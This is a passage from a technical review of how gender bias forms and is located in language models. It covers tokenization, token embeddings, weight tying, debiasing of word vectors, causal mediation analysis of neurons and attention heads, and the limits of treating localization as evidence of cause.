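Researchers can avoid the problem of frequency by training several systems on the same text and changing only how they split it into tokens. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2021) did this in *How to Split* for systems that translate English speech into French and Italian. They compared five methods, including byte-pair encoding, single characters and DPE, which trains a separate model to choose the splits.

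The test has roughly equal numbers of masculine and feminine forms. In some sentences the speakers refer to themselves, as in "I'm a student", and their voice is the only clue to gender. Others contain a clue such as *she*. The table shows accuracy on feminine forms and how much longer, in tokens, feminine sentences are than otherwise identical masculine ones.

| Language and method | Clue in the voice | Clue in the sentence | Extra tokens |
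|---|---|---|---|
| French, byte-pair encoding | 37.2% | 61.2% | 1.04% |
| French, characters | 48.2% | 65.9% | 1.37% |
| French, DPE | 49.1% | 66.2% | 2.11% |
| Italian, byte-pair encoding | 33.2% | 60.3% | 0.88% |
| Italian, characters | 48.3% | 64.7% | 0.38% |
| Italian, DPE | 44.8% | 59.3% | 0.77% |

Splitting words into characters produced more correct feminine forms than byte-pair encoding in both languages, but lowered overall translation quality by about one BLEU point. In French, DPE added the most tokens to feminine forms and still had the best feminine accuracy, so a higher token count can't be harmful in itself.

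Gaido and colleagues suggest that the position of the split matters more. Byte-pair encoding splits the French *adoptée* (the feminine of "adopted") into *adop* and *tée*, and the masculine *adopté* into *adop* and *té*, so the feminine ending has no token of its own. DPE splits *adoptée* into *adop*, *t*, *é* and *e*. The final *e* alone marks the feminine, so the system can learn it from many words and apply it to rare ones. Splitting the Spanish *doctora* into *doctor* and *a* could have the same advantage. This explanation is a hypothesis based on reading 50 output sentences per system, but it fits the French results well.

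The same researchers also trained a system with two output networks, one writing characters and the other byte-pair tokens, which shared the part that processes audio. The byte-pair output got 52.2% of the Italian feminine forms right when the voice was the only clue, up from 33.2%. Its tokens hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from what the shared part had learned. Other gains were smaller, and accuracy on Italian feminine forms with a clue in the sentence fell slightly.

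The advantage of characters may not extend to written text. Eluz and colleagues cite Libovický and colleagues (2022), who found that character-based systems translating into Czech and German were about as biased as systems with larger tokens. Much of the advantage in the speech systems came from using the speaker's voice, which a text translator doesn't have.

### Why the pronoun and translation results differ

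Representing *xe* as a single token improved Pythia's use of the pronoun, but representing feminine job titles as single tokens barely improved OpusMT's handling of them. These results are compatible because the experiments tested different words, made different comparisons and used different embeddings for the new tokens.

*Xem* is a very rare word, and neither of its pieces, *x* and *em*, indicates that it is a pronoun. A model that has seen these pieces mostly in other words must override much of what it learned about them there. Giving *xem* its own token removes this source of confusion. The pieces of a feminine job title, however, are often informative. In *doctora*, *doctor* carries the meaning and *a* marks the gender, and the model has seen both in many other combinations. Making *doctora* a single token can therefore remove useful information.

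The studies also handled frequency differently. Ovalle and colleagues held the fine-tuning text fixed and changed the tokens, so a difference in frequency can't explain the improvement. Eluz and colleagues' correlations compare words that differ in frequency, and their statistical control leaves little power to detect a modest effect. Eluz and colleagues' intervention also held the text fixed, but it gave the new embeddings far less training than Ovalle and colleagues' did. Ovalle and colleagues started from about 462,000 biographies, so even at the 10% level their models trained on forms of *xe* in many different sentences.

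Both interventions created new embeddings as well as changing the number of tokens, so neither isolates the effect of that change. A simple control would be to split *xem* into two new tokens that no other word uses. Pythia would still have to predict two tokens, but their embeddings would not be shared with unrelated words. If it then did as well as with a single new token, the shared embeddings would be the cause of its poor performance. If it did as badly as with *x* and *em*, the cause would be the extra prediction.

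## Token embeddings and the direction between he and she

Part of the benefit of giving *xem* its own token may have come from the new embedding. But researchers use *embedding* for several kinds of vector, and a finding about one kind may not hold for another.

Programs such as Word2Vec give each word one static vector, based on the words that occur near it. A token embedding is also the same in every sentence, but it may represent only part of a word, and the language model learns it together with the layers that use it. Those layers turn it into a contextual representation, so *nurse* has the same token embedding in "My brother is a nurse" and "My sister is a nurse" but a different contextual representation in each.

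Token embeddings group words partly by spelling, whereas static vectors tend to group them by meaning. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, looked up the nearest neighbours of words in the input tables of six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The neighbours of *run* were mostly variants of *run* with a capital letter or a space in front, and did not include *running* or *runner*. *She* can likewise have several rows in the table, and the relevant one after "The nurse said that" is usually *she* with a space in front.

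### From the final vector to a pronoun

Besides its input embeddings, a language model has output embeddings, which form a table in the output head with one row per vocabulary entry. If *h* is the network's final vector and $u_w$ the output embedding of token *w*, the token's score is $h\cdot u_w+b_w$, where $b_w$ is a fixed bias term that many models leave out. The probability of *w* is

$$p(w\mid c)=\frac{e^{h\cdot u_w+b_w}}{\sum_v e^{h\cdot u_v+b_v}}.$$

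The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when *she* is compared with *he*:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{she}\mid c)}{p(\text{he}\mid c)}=h\cdot(u_{\text{she}}-u_{\text{he}})+(b_{\text{she}}-b_{\text{he}}).$$

In a toy model with two-number vectors and no bias terms, if *h* = (1, 2) and the output embedding of *she* minus that of *he* is (0.5, −0.4), the log-odds of *she* over *he* are 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.4) = −0.3. *She* is then $e^{-0.3}$ = 0.74 times as likely as *he*, which gives it about 43% of the probability that the two words share. Only the component of *h* along the difference vector affects these odds, so a sentence that produced *h* = (5, 7) would give the same log-odds, 2.5 − 2.8 = −0.3.

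The bias terms add the same amount to the log-odds after every prompt, so they can shift the model's overall lean but not the stereotype gap between two jobs. That gap depends on how far the layers move *h* along the difference between the output embeddings of *she* and *he*. Replacing *nurse* with *man* in the prompt for GPT-2 changed the log-odds by about 4.55, and the whole change came from *h* because the two output embeddings stayed the same.

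Training builds the difference between the two rows out of the text. In the simplest form of training, each step changes every output embedding by

$$\Delta u_w=\eta\,(y_w-p_w)\,h,$$

where η is the learning rate and $y_w$ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. Suppose the toy model's only words are *she* and *he*, the next word is *she*, and η is 0.1. The row for *she* moves by 0.057*h* and the row for *he* by −0.057*h*. The difference becomes about (0.61, −0.17), and the share of *she* in the same context rises from 43% to 57%. Real steps are far smaller, but they add up in the same way. Contexts followed by *she* pull the difference one way and contexts followed by *he* pull it the other, most strongly when the model didn't expect the word.

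### One table or two

Some developers use a single table for input and output, a practice called weight tying. GPT-2, BERT and Gemma share one table, while OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have two. Alibaba ties the tables in Qwen 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters and keeps them separate in those with 8 billion or more. Tying saves a larger share of the parameters in small models. The two tables make up 73.4% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model but 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

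A shared row for *nurse* is used both to represent *nurse* in the input and to compute the score for *nurse* as the next word. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that the second use shapes the row more. They compared a version of OLMo 1B that has a shared table with one that has two, after aligning the tables with the best linear mapping. The shared rows had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the separate output rows and 0.525 with the input rows. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of Dolma, but the pattern also held in a comparison of GPT-Neo and Pythia, which were both trained on the Pile (0.637 for output rows and 0.507 for input rows).

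This seems to be because the output side supplies about 70% of the training signal in the first 1,000 steps. When Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input side's signal by five, the shared table became slightly more like an input table, and its similarity to the output rows fell from 0.384 to 0.369 at an early checkpoint.

This could matter for gender, although they didn't test it. A separate input row for *nurse* adapts to whatever helps the model predict later words, including pronouns, while an output row adapts to the text that comes before *nurse*. A shared row might therefore carry a different amount of information about the pronouns that tend to follow than a separate input row would.

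### Removing a gender direction from word vectors

Researchers studied the direction between *he* and *she* in static word vectors before they studied it in language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues used 300-dimensional Word2Vec vectors trained on Google News. They subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten word pairs, such as *she* and *he* or *mother* and *father*, and looked for a direction the differences shared. One direction accounted for most of the variation.

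Occupations were arranged by gender stereotype along the line from *he* to *she*. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the *she* end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* were at the *he* end. An occupation's position correlated at 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped it was. The positions also correlated at 0.81 with those in vectors that a different program had learned from web pages, so the pattern wasn't limited to Word2Vec or to news.

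The researchers then removed the direction from words that have no gender by definition. If *g* is the gender direction, with length one, the new vector for a word *w* is

$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}.$$

The method left words such as *brother* and *queen* gendered, but adjusted pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that both words were equally far from every neutral word. *Babysit*, for example, would then be as close to *grandmother* as to *grandfather*. Measured by these distances, the method removed the bias completely.

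In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that much of the gender information remained in the edited vectors. They took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words in the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to sort the edited vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 words also predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

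The similarity between two words explains why. Splitting each vector into its part along *g* and the remainder, marked ⊥, gives

$$w\cdot v=(w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)+w_\perp\cdot v_\perp.$$

Removing *g* deletes only the first term, which is usually tiny. Across 327 occupations, the average size of *w* · *g* was 0.08, so the first term for two typical occupations is about 0.006, on a scale where identical words score 1. The second term remains, and it includes all the other similarities that *nurse* and *receptionist* get from occurring in similar texts. Words that leaned toward the same pronoun therefore stay close together after the edit.

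Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect links themselves. *Receptionist* and *bookkeeper* were among the five occupations closest to *softball* as opposed to *football*. The edit removed *receptionist* from the top five but not *bookkeeper*.

Some of the remaining grouping reflects subject matter rather than stereotypes. The most male-leaning words in Gonen and Goldberg's test included *rookie* and *training camp*, which any good embeddings would place close together because both are about sport. The 92.5% figure therefore overstates how much stereotyping remained. But a network could still use these groupings to guess gender. If the input embedding of *nurse* resembles those of other words that often precede *she*, the layers can learn to move *h* towards *she*, even if the embedding of *nurse* has no component along *g*.

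Newer models also have a dominant gender direction in their contextual representations. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) describes looking for this direction in four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, using nine gendered word pairs averaged over 6,000 contexts. One direction explained far more of the differences within pairs than any other. Random word pairs in Llama gave no dominant direction. The result shows how the models separate words like *she* and *he*, but by Gonen and Goldberg's argument it doesn't mean that one direction contains all the models' information about gender.

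### *The Birth of Bias*

In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) followed a small language model through training to see how gender gets into an embedding table. They trained the model, an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network), three times on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, making 40 passes through the text each time. Its vocabulary consisted of 50,000 whole words, so no words were split into smaller tokens, and it used the same embedding table for input and output.

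A simple classifier, tested at many points in training, could tell the female word from the male one in pairs such as *daughter* and *son* about 85% of the time after the first pass through the training data and 93% after the third. One number in each embedding came to hold most of this information. Used alone, it was useless to the classifier at the start but gave 90% accuracy after about four passes. It mainly distinguished female words from all others, while information about male words was spread over the rest of the embedding.

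The embeddings of 54 occupations spread out along the gender direction at the same time. Early in the first pass, a word's frequency best predicted its position. Later, the better predictor was how much more the word co-occurred with male words than with female ones. *Nurse*, which occurred 783 times in the text, leaned female sooner than *receptionist*, which occurred 66 times. The positions also came to correlate with US employment figures, at about 0.4. The model wasn't trained on those figures, so the pattern must have come from the text, although the researchers couldn't identify which features of the text produced it.

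They also tested whether the embeddings affected what the network computed. They scored sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" by whether the network's final vector was more similar to its vector for the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Across occupations, this score correlated with the position of the occupation's embedding at 0.6.

Then they found the direction that best separated male from female words in the embeddings, removed it from every embedding, and repeated the procedure on what was left. Three rounds greatly reduced the bias in the sentence scores and barely affected the model's ability to predict text, but from the fourth round its predictions got worse. In the embeddings, the first round reduced the female lean of stereotyped jobs and increased the male lean, but in the sentence scores it mainly reduced the male lean. The researchers had no satisfying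 explanation for this difference.

The edit shows that the network uses gender information in its input embeddings, because the sentence score comes from the final vector, before the output table affects it. It is weaker evidence about stereotypes, because the edit changed *man* and *woman* as well as *nurse*. That would make the two comparison sentences more alike and shrink the score for every occupation, even if the network still linked nurses with women. The study also didn't measure which pronouns the model would write. A better test would edit only the embedding rows for occupations and then measure the log-odds of *she* against *he*.

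### Grammatical gender and social gender

In Spanish, *mesa* (table) is feminine and *libro* (book) is masculine, and articles and adjectives have to agree with them. *Mesa* therefore occurs near feminine forms because of grammar, not because of any connection to women. A direction that mixes grammatical and social gender could make *mesa* appear to be associated with women.

*Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) reports an early attempt to separate grammatical from semantic gender in static vectors. The researchers estimated a grammatical direction from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, and a semantic direction from words that are male or female by definition. They then subtracted the grammatical part from the semantic direction. Masculine and feminine job titles were equally far from the middle along the grammatical direction, but along the semantic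 direction, feminine titles were further to the female side than masculine titles were to the male side.

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, extended this to contextual representations from four encoders. They collected about 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each of Spanish and French, half masculine and half feminine. They put each noun into neutral template sentences and took natural sentences from Wikipedia. The simplest estimate of the grammatical gender direction, the average masculine noun vector minus the average feminine one, was the most successful.

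They removed this direction from nouns that they hadn't used to estimate it, and from 100 pairs of job titles per language, such as *profesor* and *profesora*. On average, the gap between masculine and feminine shrank by 93% for the nouns and 18% for the job titles. Grammatical and social gender therefore seem to lie along partly different directions in these encoders.

The paper describes the gap behind the 82% in two ways. The results make sense only if the gap is the distance along a separate direction for social gender. The other description uses the direction that the researchers removed, but every word scores exactly zero on that direction afterwards, so no gap could remain. Even along the social gender direction, part of the remaining gap reflects the fact that a *profesora* is a woman, which is not a stereotype.

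Xiao and Li conclude that template sentences give the purest grammatical direction. Templates removed more of the noun gap than natural sentences in all six combinations of language and model. But in three of the six, at least one version of the natural sentences scored higher on the combined score, which also measures how well the job titles are kept apart.

### Do embedding choices have an effect of their own?

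Most of the evidence suggests that embeddings reflect the training text. An embedding table starts out as random numbers. In OLMo 2 and Pythia models with a billion parameters, Yahia and colleagues compared the models' stereotyped preferences with word co-occurrence in their own training text, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no positive correlation before training, but a reliable one from step 2,000 onwards. Their test covers all kinds of bias and the whole network, but it would be surprising if gender in the embeddings were an exception. The tokenization experiments showed that fine-tuning only the embeddings can change which pronouns or job titles a model uses, but there too the new text determined what the embeddings learned.

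The design of the embedding table could still affect how accurately a model reflects gender patterns in its training text. To test this, researchers would have to train models on the same data while varying the table's starting values, its size, or whether the input and output layers share it, and then compare the models' gender associations.

The effect of starting values has come closest to being tested. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five sizes of Pythia with nine new random seeds each. A seed sets the order of the training text and the starting values of all the weights, not just the embeddings. Gender scores varied a lot between seeds, but the researchers suspect that unreliable benchmarks explain this more than real differences in bias do.

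On the gender items in StereoSet, scores had a standard deviation of 1.36 points across Yahia and colleagues' ten Pythia seeds and 1.65 points across their 25 text mixtures. If seeds add the same amount of variation in both groups, independently of the text, then the text mixtures account for a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, less than the seeds. The same calculation for CrowS-Pairs gives 2.4 points for the text and 1.3 for the seeds, so which source of variation is larger depends on the benchmark.

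The average bias score can also stay steady while the scores of individual jobs change. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that the bias scores of individual professions had a correlation of only about 0.60 between training runs with different seeds. The seed sets the model's random starting values and the order of the training text, so it can change which jobs the model stereotypes most. But this randomness isn't skewed toward either gender, so it can't explain why models so often link nurses with women.

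The experiments on the design of the embedding table didn't measure gender. Lopardo and colleagues compared the geometry of shared and separate tables and the models' general performance. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) describes transformers whose input embeddings were fixed vectors based on the visual appearance of characters. These models beat matching models with trainable embeddings on a test of reasoning and knowledge, so associations between words don't have to be stored in the input table. Such a model could presumably still learn to write *she* after *nurse*, using its layers and output table.

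Shravan also replaced the input table of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with a fixed code for the letters in each token and their positions, followed by a learned projection. With the same training text and three seeds, the new model's prediction loss was 2.5% lower. The original model used one table for both input and output, so the change also gave the new model a separate output table and more trainable parameters. Such a code would give *doctor* and *doctora* similar vectors from the start, however rare *doctora* was. This might help with feminine job titles, but nobody seems to have tested it.

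Embedding size is the hardest design choice to isolate. In an ordinary transformer, the embeddings are as long as the vectors in every layer, so longer embeddings mean a larger network. ALBERT avoids this by storing short embeddings and expanding them. It showed more stereotyping than BERT on the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs, but it also reuses the same weights in every layer, so the embeddings may not be the reason.

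Table sharing would be much easier to test. Researchers could train two small models on the same text, one with a shared table and one with separate tables, repeat both runs with several seeds, and compare the log-odds of *she* and *he* across occupations. Shravan's experiment was about the right size for this, at 2.5 billion tokens per run.

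## Where gender information is processed inside a trained model

The embedding of *nurse* can affect the next pronoun only if the layers carry its information to the end of the prompt. Researchers can trace this path by changing one component of a trained model at a time and measuring the effect on the odds of *he* and *she*.

### Causal mediation step by step

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. For example, if a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin in response, the aspirin mediates the drug's effect on their health. For a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, and the mediator is a component such as a neuron or an attention head. A neuron here means one number in a layer's vector for a word, and an attention head is one of the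 parallel units that make up an attention block.

Besides copying a component's value from the *man* run into the nurse run, Vig and colleagues did the reverse, running the *man* prompt while they held the component at its value from the nurse run. Let *y*(*x*, *z*) be the ratio of *he* to *she* when the prompt contains the word *x* and the component has the value it takes with the word *z*. The three effects are

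$$\text{total}=\frac{y(\text{man},\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse},\text{nurse})}-1,$$

$$\text{indirect}=\frac{y(\text{nurse},\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse},\text{nurse})}-1,\qquad \text{direct}=\frac{y(\text{man},\text{nurse})}{y(\text{nurse},\text{nurse})}-1.$$

GPT-2's ratio of *he* to *she* was 0.14 with *nurse* and 13.1 with *man*, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Suppose overwriting one neuron in the *nurse* run raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, and holding the same neuron fixed in the *man* run gives 12.6. The same calculation gives an indirect effect of 0.5 through that neuron and a direct effect, which bypasses it, of 89. For professions with a male stereotype, the researchers used *woman* instead of *man* and measured the ratio of *she* to *he*.

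A large total effect doesn't by itself show a strong stereotype, because *man* is male by definition. A model that assigned *he* and *she* equal probability for a nurse would start from a ratio of 1, and if *man* still gave a ratio of 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1. The method therefore also picks up components that only match *he* to *man*.

### Neurons and attention heads in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues combined 169 professions with 17 sentence openings. The total effect averaged 112 in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, and 0.12 in a copy with random weights. Both models have the same architecture and tokenizer, so these produce almost none of the effect without training. But training combines them with the text and the objective, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

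The figure of 112 also depends heavily on how the test is set up, so such figures are useful mainly for comparisons within one study. *What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) reports a total effect of only 2.9 for GPT-2 small, using 169 professions and four sentence openings.

In the neuron experiments, the researchers overwrote values at the position of the profession word. The neurons with the strongest effects were in the embeddings and the first layer. Overwriting about 4% of all neurons was enough to match the effect of overwriting every one, and 57% of those were in the embeddings and first layer. The method partly explains why these early layers stand out. The two prompts differ in a single word, so overwriting the whole embedding of *nurse* with that of *man* is the same as typing *man*, and it has to produce the total effect. By the later layers, attention has already carried some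 of the information to the words that follow, and changing values at the profession's position no longer affects that information. The small number of neurons needed is therefore more informative than their location.

Neurons also had much larger effects together than separately. In GPT-2 small, their separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, while overwriting all of them at once produced an indirect effect of 112. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but much of it may come from measuring effects as ratios. If 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 4%, their separate effects also add up to 4.0, but together they multiply the ratio by about 50, even if no neuron changes what another does.

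The best-known result on attention heads comes from a different test, based on WinoBias. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" fits if *she* is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if *she* is the farmer. The researchers changed *she* to *he* and measured the change in the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities. They then copied each head's attention weights, which set how much the pronoun's position draws on each earlier word, from the *he* version into the *she* version. A search found ten heads that together matched the effect of all 144, and the first six it picked were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. Most of the other heads contributed little, and many had the opposite effect.

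The total effect in this test was only 0.25, measured on the 87 of 160 sentences that remained after the researchers dropped those with a negative or very small effect. Over all 160 sentences, it was 0.115. The ten heads therefore account for a modest effect in sentences selected because they showed one.

To test gender-neutral wording, Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with *person* and measured the probability of *they*. The total effect was only 7.5 in GPT-2 small. When they examined GPT-2 medium layer by layer, the effect was spread fairly evenly across the layers. They infer that the models had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. However, *they* after "The accountant said that" can also mean a group of people.

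GPT-2's exact pattern of neuron effects didn't appear in five other transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa. In most, the effects shrank gradually from layer to layer, while in Transformer-XL they grew over the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues had no convincing explanation for these differences. In a large BERT model, whether a few heads dominated depended on the scoring rule.

These results can't show how token splitting affects GPT-2's handling of gender, because the researchers left out every profession that the model splits. All 169 professions they tested are single tokens.

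### Later searches in GPT-2 and LLaMA

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) searched GPT-2 small for the attention heads that affect which pronoun the model predicts after prompts like "The nurse said that". They changed each head's output at the last word of the prompt. Three search methods agreed on five of their top ten heads, and most of the heads were in the last layers rather than the middle ones.

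They then fine-tuned different parts of the model on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. On CrowS-Pairs, fine-tuning the ten heads from one search lowered the stereotype score from 0.58 to 0.55, while fine-tuning ten random heads made no difference. On WinoBias, fine-tuning the located heads worked no better than fine-tuning random ones, and fine-tuning the whole model worked best. Heads that affect which pronoun the model chooses may therefore have little effect on how it works out whom a pronoun refers to.

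Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, studied feed-forward blocks in Meta's LLaMA and tried to separate stereotypes from gender by definition. They added noise to the profession word, which scrambled the prediction, and then restored the original output of one block at one position. For each restored block they fitted

$$p(\text{he})-p(\text{she})=a_s x_s+a_f x_f+b,$$

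where $x_s$ and $x_f$ are people's ratings of how male a profession is by stereotype and by definition. *Lifeguard*, for instance, scores 0.6 by stereotype and 0 by definition. In the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, the ratings best predicted the restored effects in layers 0 to 5 at the profession word and in layers 18 to 25 at the last word.

DAMA edits the later layers because they seemed to carry less information about the gender in a word's definition. It replaces a block's output matrix *W* with (*I* − *P*)*W*, where *P* projects onto the directions most closely associated with the choice of pronoun. This removes whatever the block would have added along those directions.

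| Measure in LLaMA 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of stereotype on the pronoun ($a_s$) | 0.235 | −0.005 |
| Influence of gender by definition ($a_f$) | 0.320 | 0.038 |
| WinoBias accuracy gap | 40.3 points | 31.5 points |
| StereoSet gender score (50% is ideal) | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 26.1 | 28.9 |

The edit removed the stereotype from the pronoun test, but it also removed 88% of the influence of words that are gendered by definition. The edited model would presumably have little preference for *she* after a prompt about a waitress, which is an error rather than an improvement in fairness. The WinoBias gap shrank by only about a fifth, so much of the stereotyping in that task must pass through parts of the model that the edit did not change.

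### Smaller units: connections, directions and single neurons

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, scored the connections between the models' components, using prompts such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". As a substitute word, they used *broadcaster*, a profession for which the models had little gender preference, rather than a gendered word. The most important connections were mainly in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 small and in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 of Llama 2.

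Disrupting those connections lowered the gender bias score by 22% in GPT-2 small and 29% in Llama 2. It also made both models slightly worse at judging grammar and recognizing names. In GPT-2 large, the bias score fell by 3% and grammar judgments got 6% worse, so these connections were hardly specific to gender.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divided the weight matrices of GPT-2 small into simpler pieces. A matrix *M* can always be written as

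$$M=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Each piece responds to the part of the incoming vector along one direction, $u_k$, and adds a multiple of another direction, $v_k$, to the output. Ahmad and colleagues tested the pieces on a task where the model must choose the pronoun for a person mentioned earlier. When they fed about 97% of the pieces values from an altered prompt, accuracy fell only from 77% to 75%. Scaling a single direction flipped the model's choice between *he* and *she*. The task has a right answer, so these directions help with ordinary grammatical agreement and aren't necessarily a source of stereotypes. The researchers add that they haven't established what each direction causes in the model's normal operation.

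*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that respond differently to feminine, masculine and neutral sentences. With the study's larger set of sentences, the number of these neurons peaked sharply in the first one to three layers of both models. The researchers then asked each model to rewrite sentences in a given gender while they switched off the neurons for the other two.

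The proportion of gendered words in the rewrites changed by less than one percentage point in every comparison. The benefit was clearer in human judgments of 200 rewrites, where the intended gender was correct in about 97% of cases, up from 86%. Switching off the neurons picked by two older methods often changed the output much more, but less selectively.

### Why the locations differ

| Study | Model | What the researchers examined | Main location |
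|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Neurons at the profession word | Embeddings and first layer |
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Attention from a pronoun in WinoBias | Middle layers |
| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Attention heads at the last word | Last layers |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Feed-forward blocks at all positions | Early layers at the profession, mid-upper layers at the last word |
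| Chandna and colleagues | Llama 2 | Connections between components | Early layers and the last two |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Feed-forward neurons in gendered sentences | First one to three layers |

Much of the disagreement probably arises because studies examine different words in the prompt. Information about gender starts at the profession and has to reach the last word before the model can predict a pronoun. Researchers who change neurons at *nurse* will therefore see effects in early layers, while those who change attention heads at *that* will see them in late layers. The LLaMA results support this explanation because they show both locations in one model. Chintam and colleagues also suggest that the late heads carry gender information from the profession to the end of the sentence.

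The task matters too. In the WinoBias test, the model has to connect a pronoun already in the prompt with one of two people, whereas in the nurse prompt it has to produce the pronoun. You et al. selected neurons using sentences that contain words like *actress* and *she*, so some of their early neurons may simply detect gendered words and not respond to *nurse*.

A search can also find only the kind of component it tests. Chintam and colleagues restricted two of their three searches to attention heads, while Limisiewicz and colleagues focused on feed-forward blocks because the effects of attention were more spread out. The choice of statistic can change the result even with the same models and sentences. The two older methods You and colleagues tried found more neurons in later layers.

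Probing, which doesn't change any component, points to yet another location. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, trained simple classifiers to predict a person's gender from each layer's representation of a biography. In encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, gender was easiest to predict from the final layer. This result doesn't conflict with the others, because a layer can contain information that doesn't affect what the model writes.

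### From location to cause

Such experiments do not necessarily show that an attention head or an embedding is the source of a model's stereotype. The argument that they do has four steps.

1. Changing a component changes the odds of *she* against *he*.
2. The model therefore uses that component to connect *nurse* with *she*.
3. The component belongs to the network's design or to its embedding table.
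4. The design or the embeddings therefore caused the model to connect *nurse* with *she*.

Experiments strongly support the claim that changing certain components can change the pronoun a model produces. Whether they also show that the model normally uses those components for gender depends on the kind of change. Copying a component's value from a run on a prompt containing *man* tests a difference that the model computes itself, so it is good evidence that the component passes that difference on. An edit designed to change the output is weaker evidence, because any component that can move the final vector along the difference between the output embeddings of *she* and *he* can change the pronoun, even if it ordinarily has little to do with gender.

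Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this problem with truthfulness. They started with the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to randomly chosen heads usually did little. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and editing a single head was enough in five cases.

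Research on factual knowledge supports the same conclusion. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that *causal tracing*, the noise-and-restore method that Limisiewicz and colleagues adapted for LLaMA, doesn't predict which layer is best to edit when replacing a stored fact.

For gender, some evidence suggests that location does matter. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) reports that changing under 0.5% of a model's weights shifted its bias as intended when the researchers located those weights by comparing a stereotyped version of the model with an anti-stereotyped one. Edits without that step had little or no effect. When Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned random heads, CrowS-Pairs scores didn't improve either. Neither result rules out that a better edit would have worked elsewhere, as it did for truthfulness.

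The argument fails at its conclusion, even if the model really does use the component. Every association a model has learned must be stored somewhere in its weights, whatever its origin. If *T* stands for training, the weights θ are

$$\theta=T(A,D,K,s),$$

where *A* is the network's design, *D* the training text, *K* the tokenizer and *s* the random seed. Mediation analysis and edits begin with a finished θ. They can show which parts of the model carry the association and what happens to the output when those parts change. They can't measure the effect of *A*, *D* or *K*, because none of these varies during the experiment. A head that connects *nurse* with *she* may do so because the text put the association there, and the retraining experiments show that editing pronouns in the text can change such associations.

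Jeoung and Diesner applied the same analysis to GPT-2 after training it further on text that included gender-swapped sentences. The total effect fell from 2.9 to 2.0, the neurons in the embeddings and first layer changed most, and the most influential attention heads moved to different layers. But the total effect fell even further, to 1.9, in a second version trained on the same corpus with extra random deactivation of neurons instead of swapped words, so the drop can't be attributed to the swapped words.

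Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found a clearer difference in a large BERT model. On their scale, higher values mean that gender is easier to predict. The final layer scored 23.1 in the original model, 12.0 in a version pretrained on gender-swapped text, and 20.3 in a version trained on such text only after pretraining. Pretraining with extra dropout, which randomly deactivates parts of the network during training, also lowered the score, though by less, so some of the reduction may come from retraining rather than from the gender-swapped text.

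An association can also move within a model while the measured bias stays the same. Chandna and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on Shakespeare, which did not change the measured bias. When they searched again with prompts about nationality, the set of most important connections had changed noticeably in all three models.

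## How training after pretraining changes the gender of generated people

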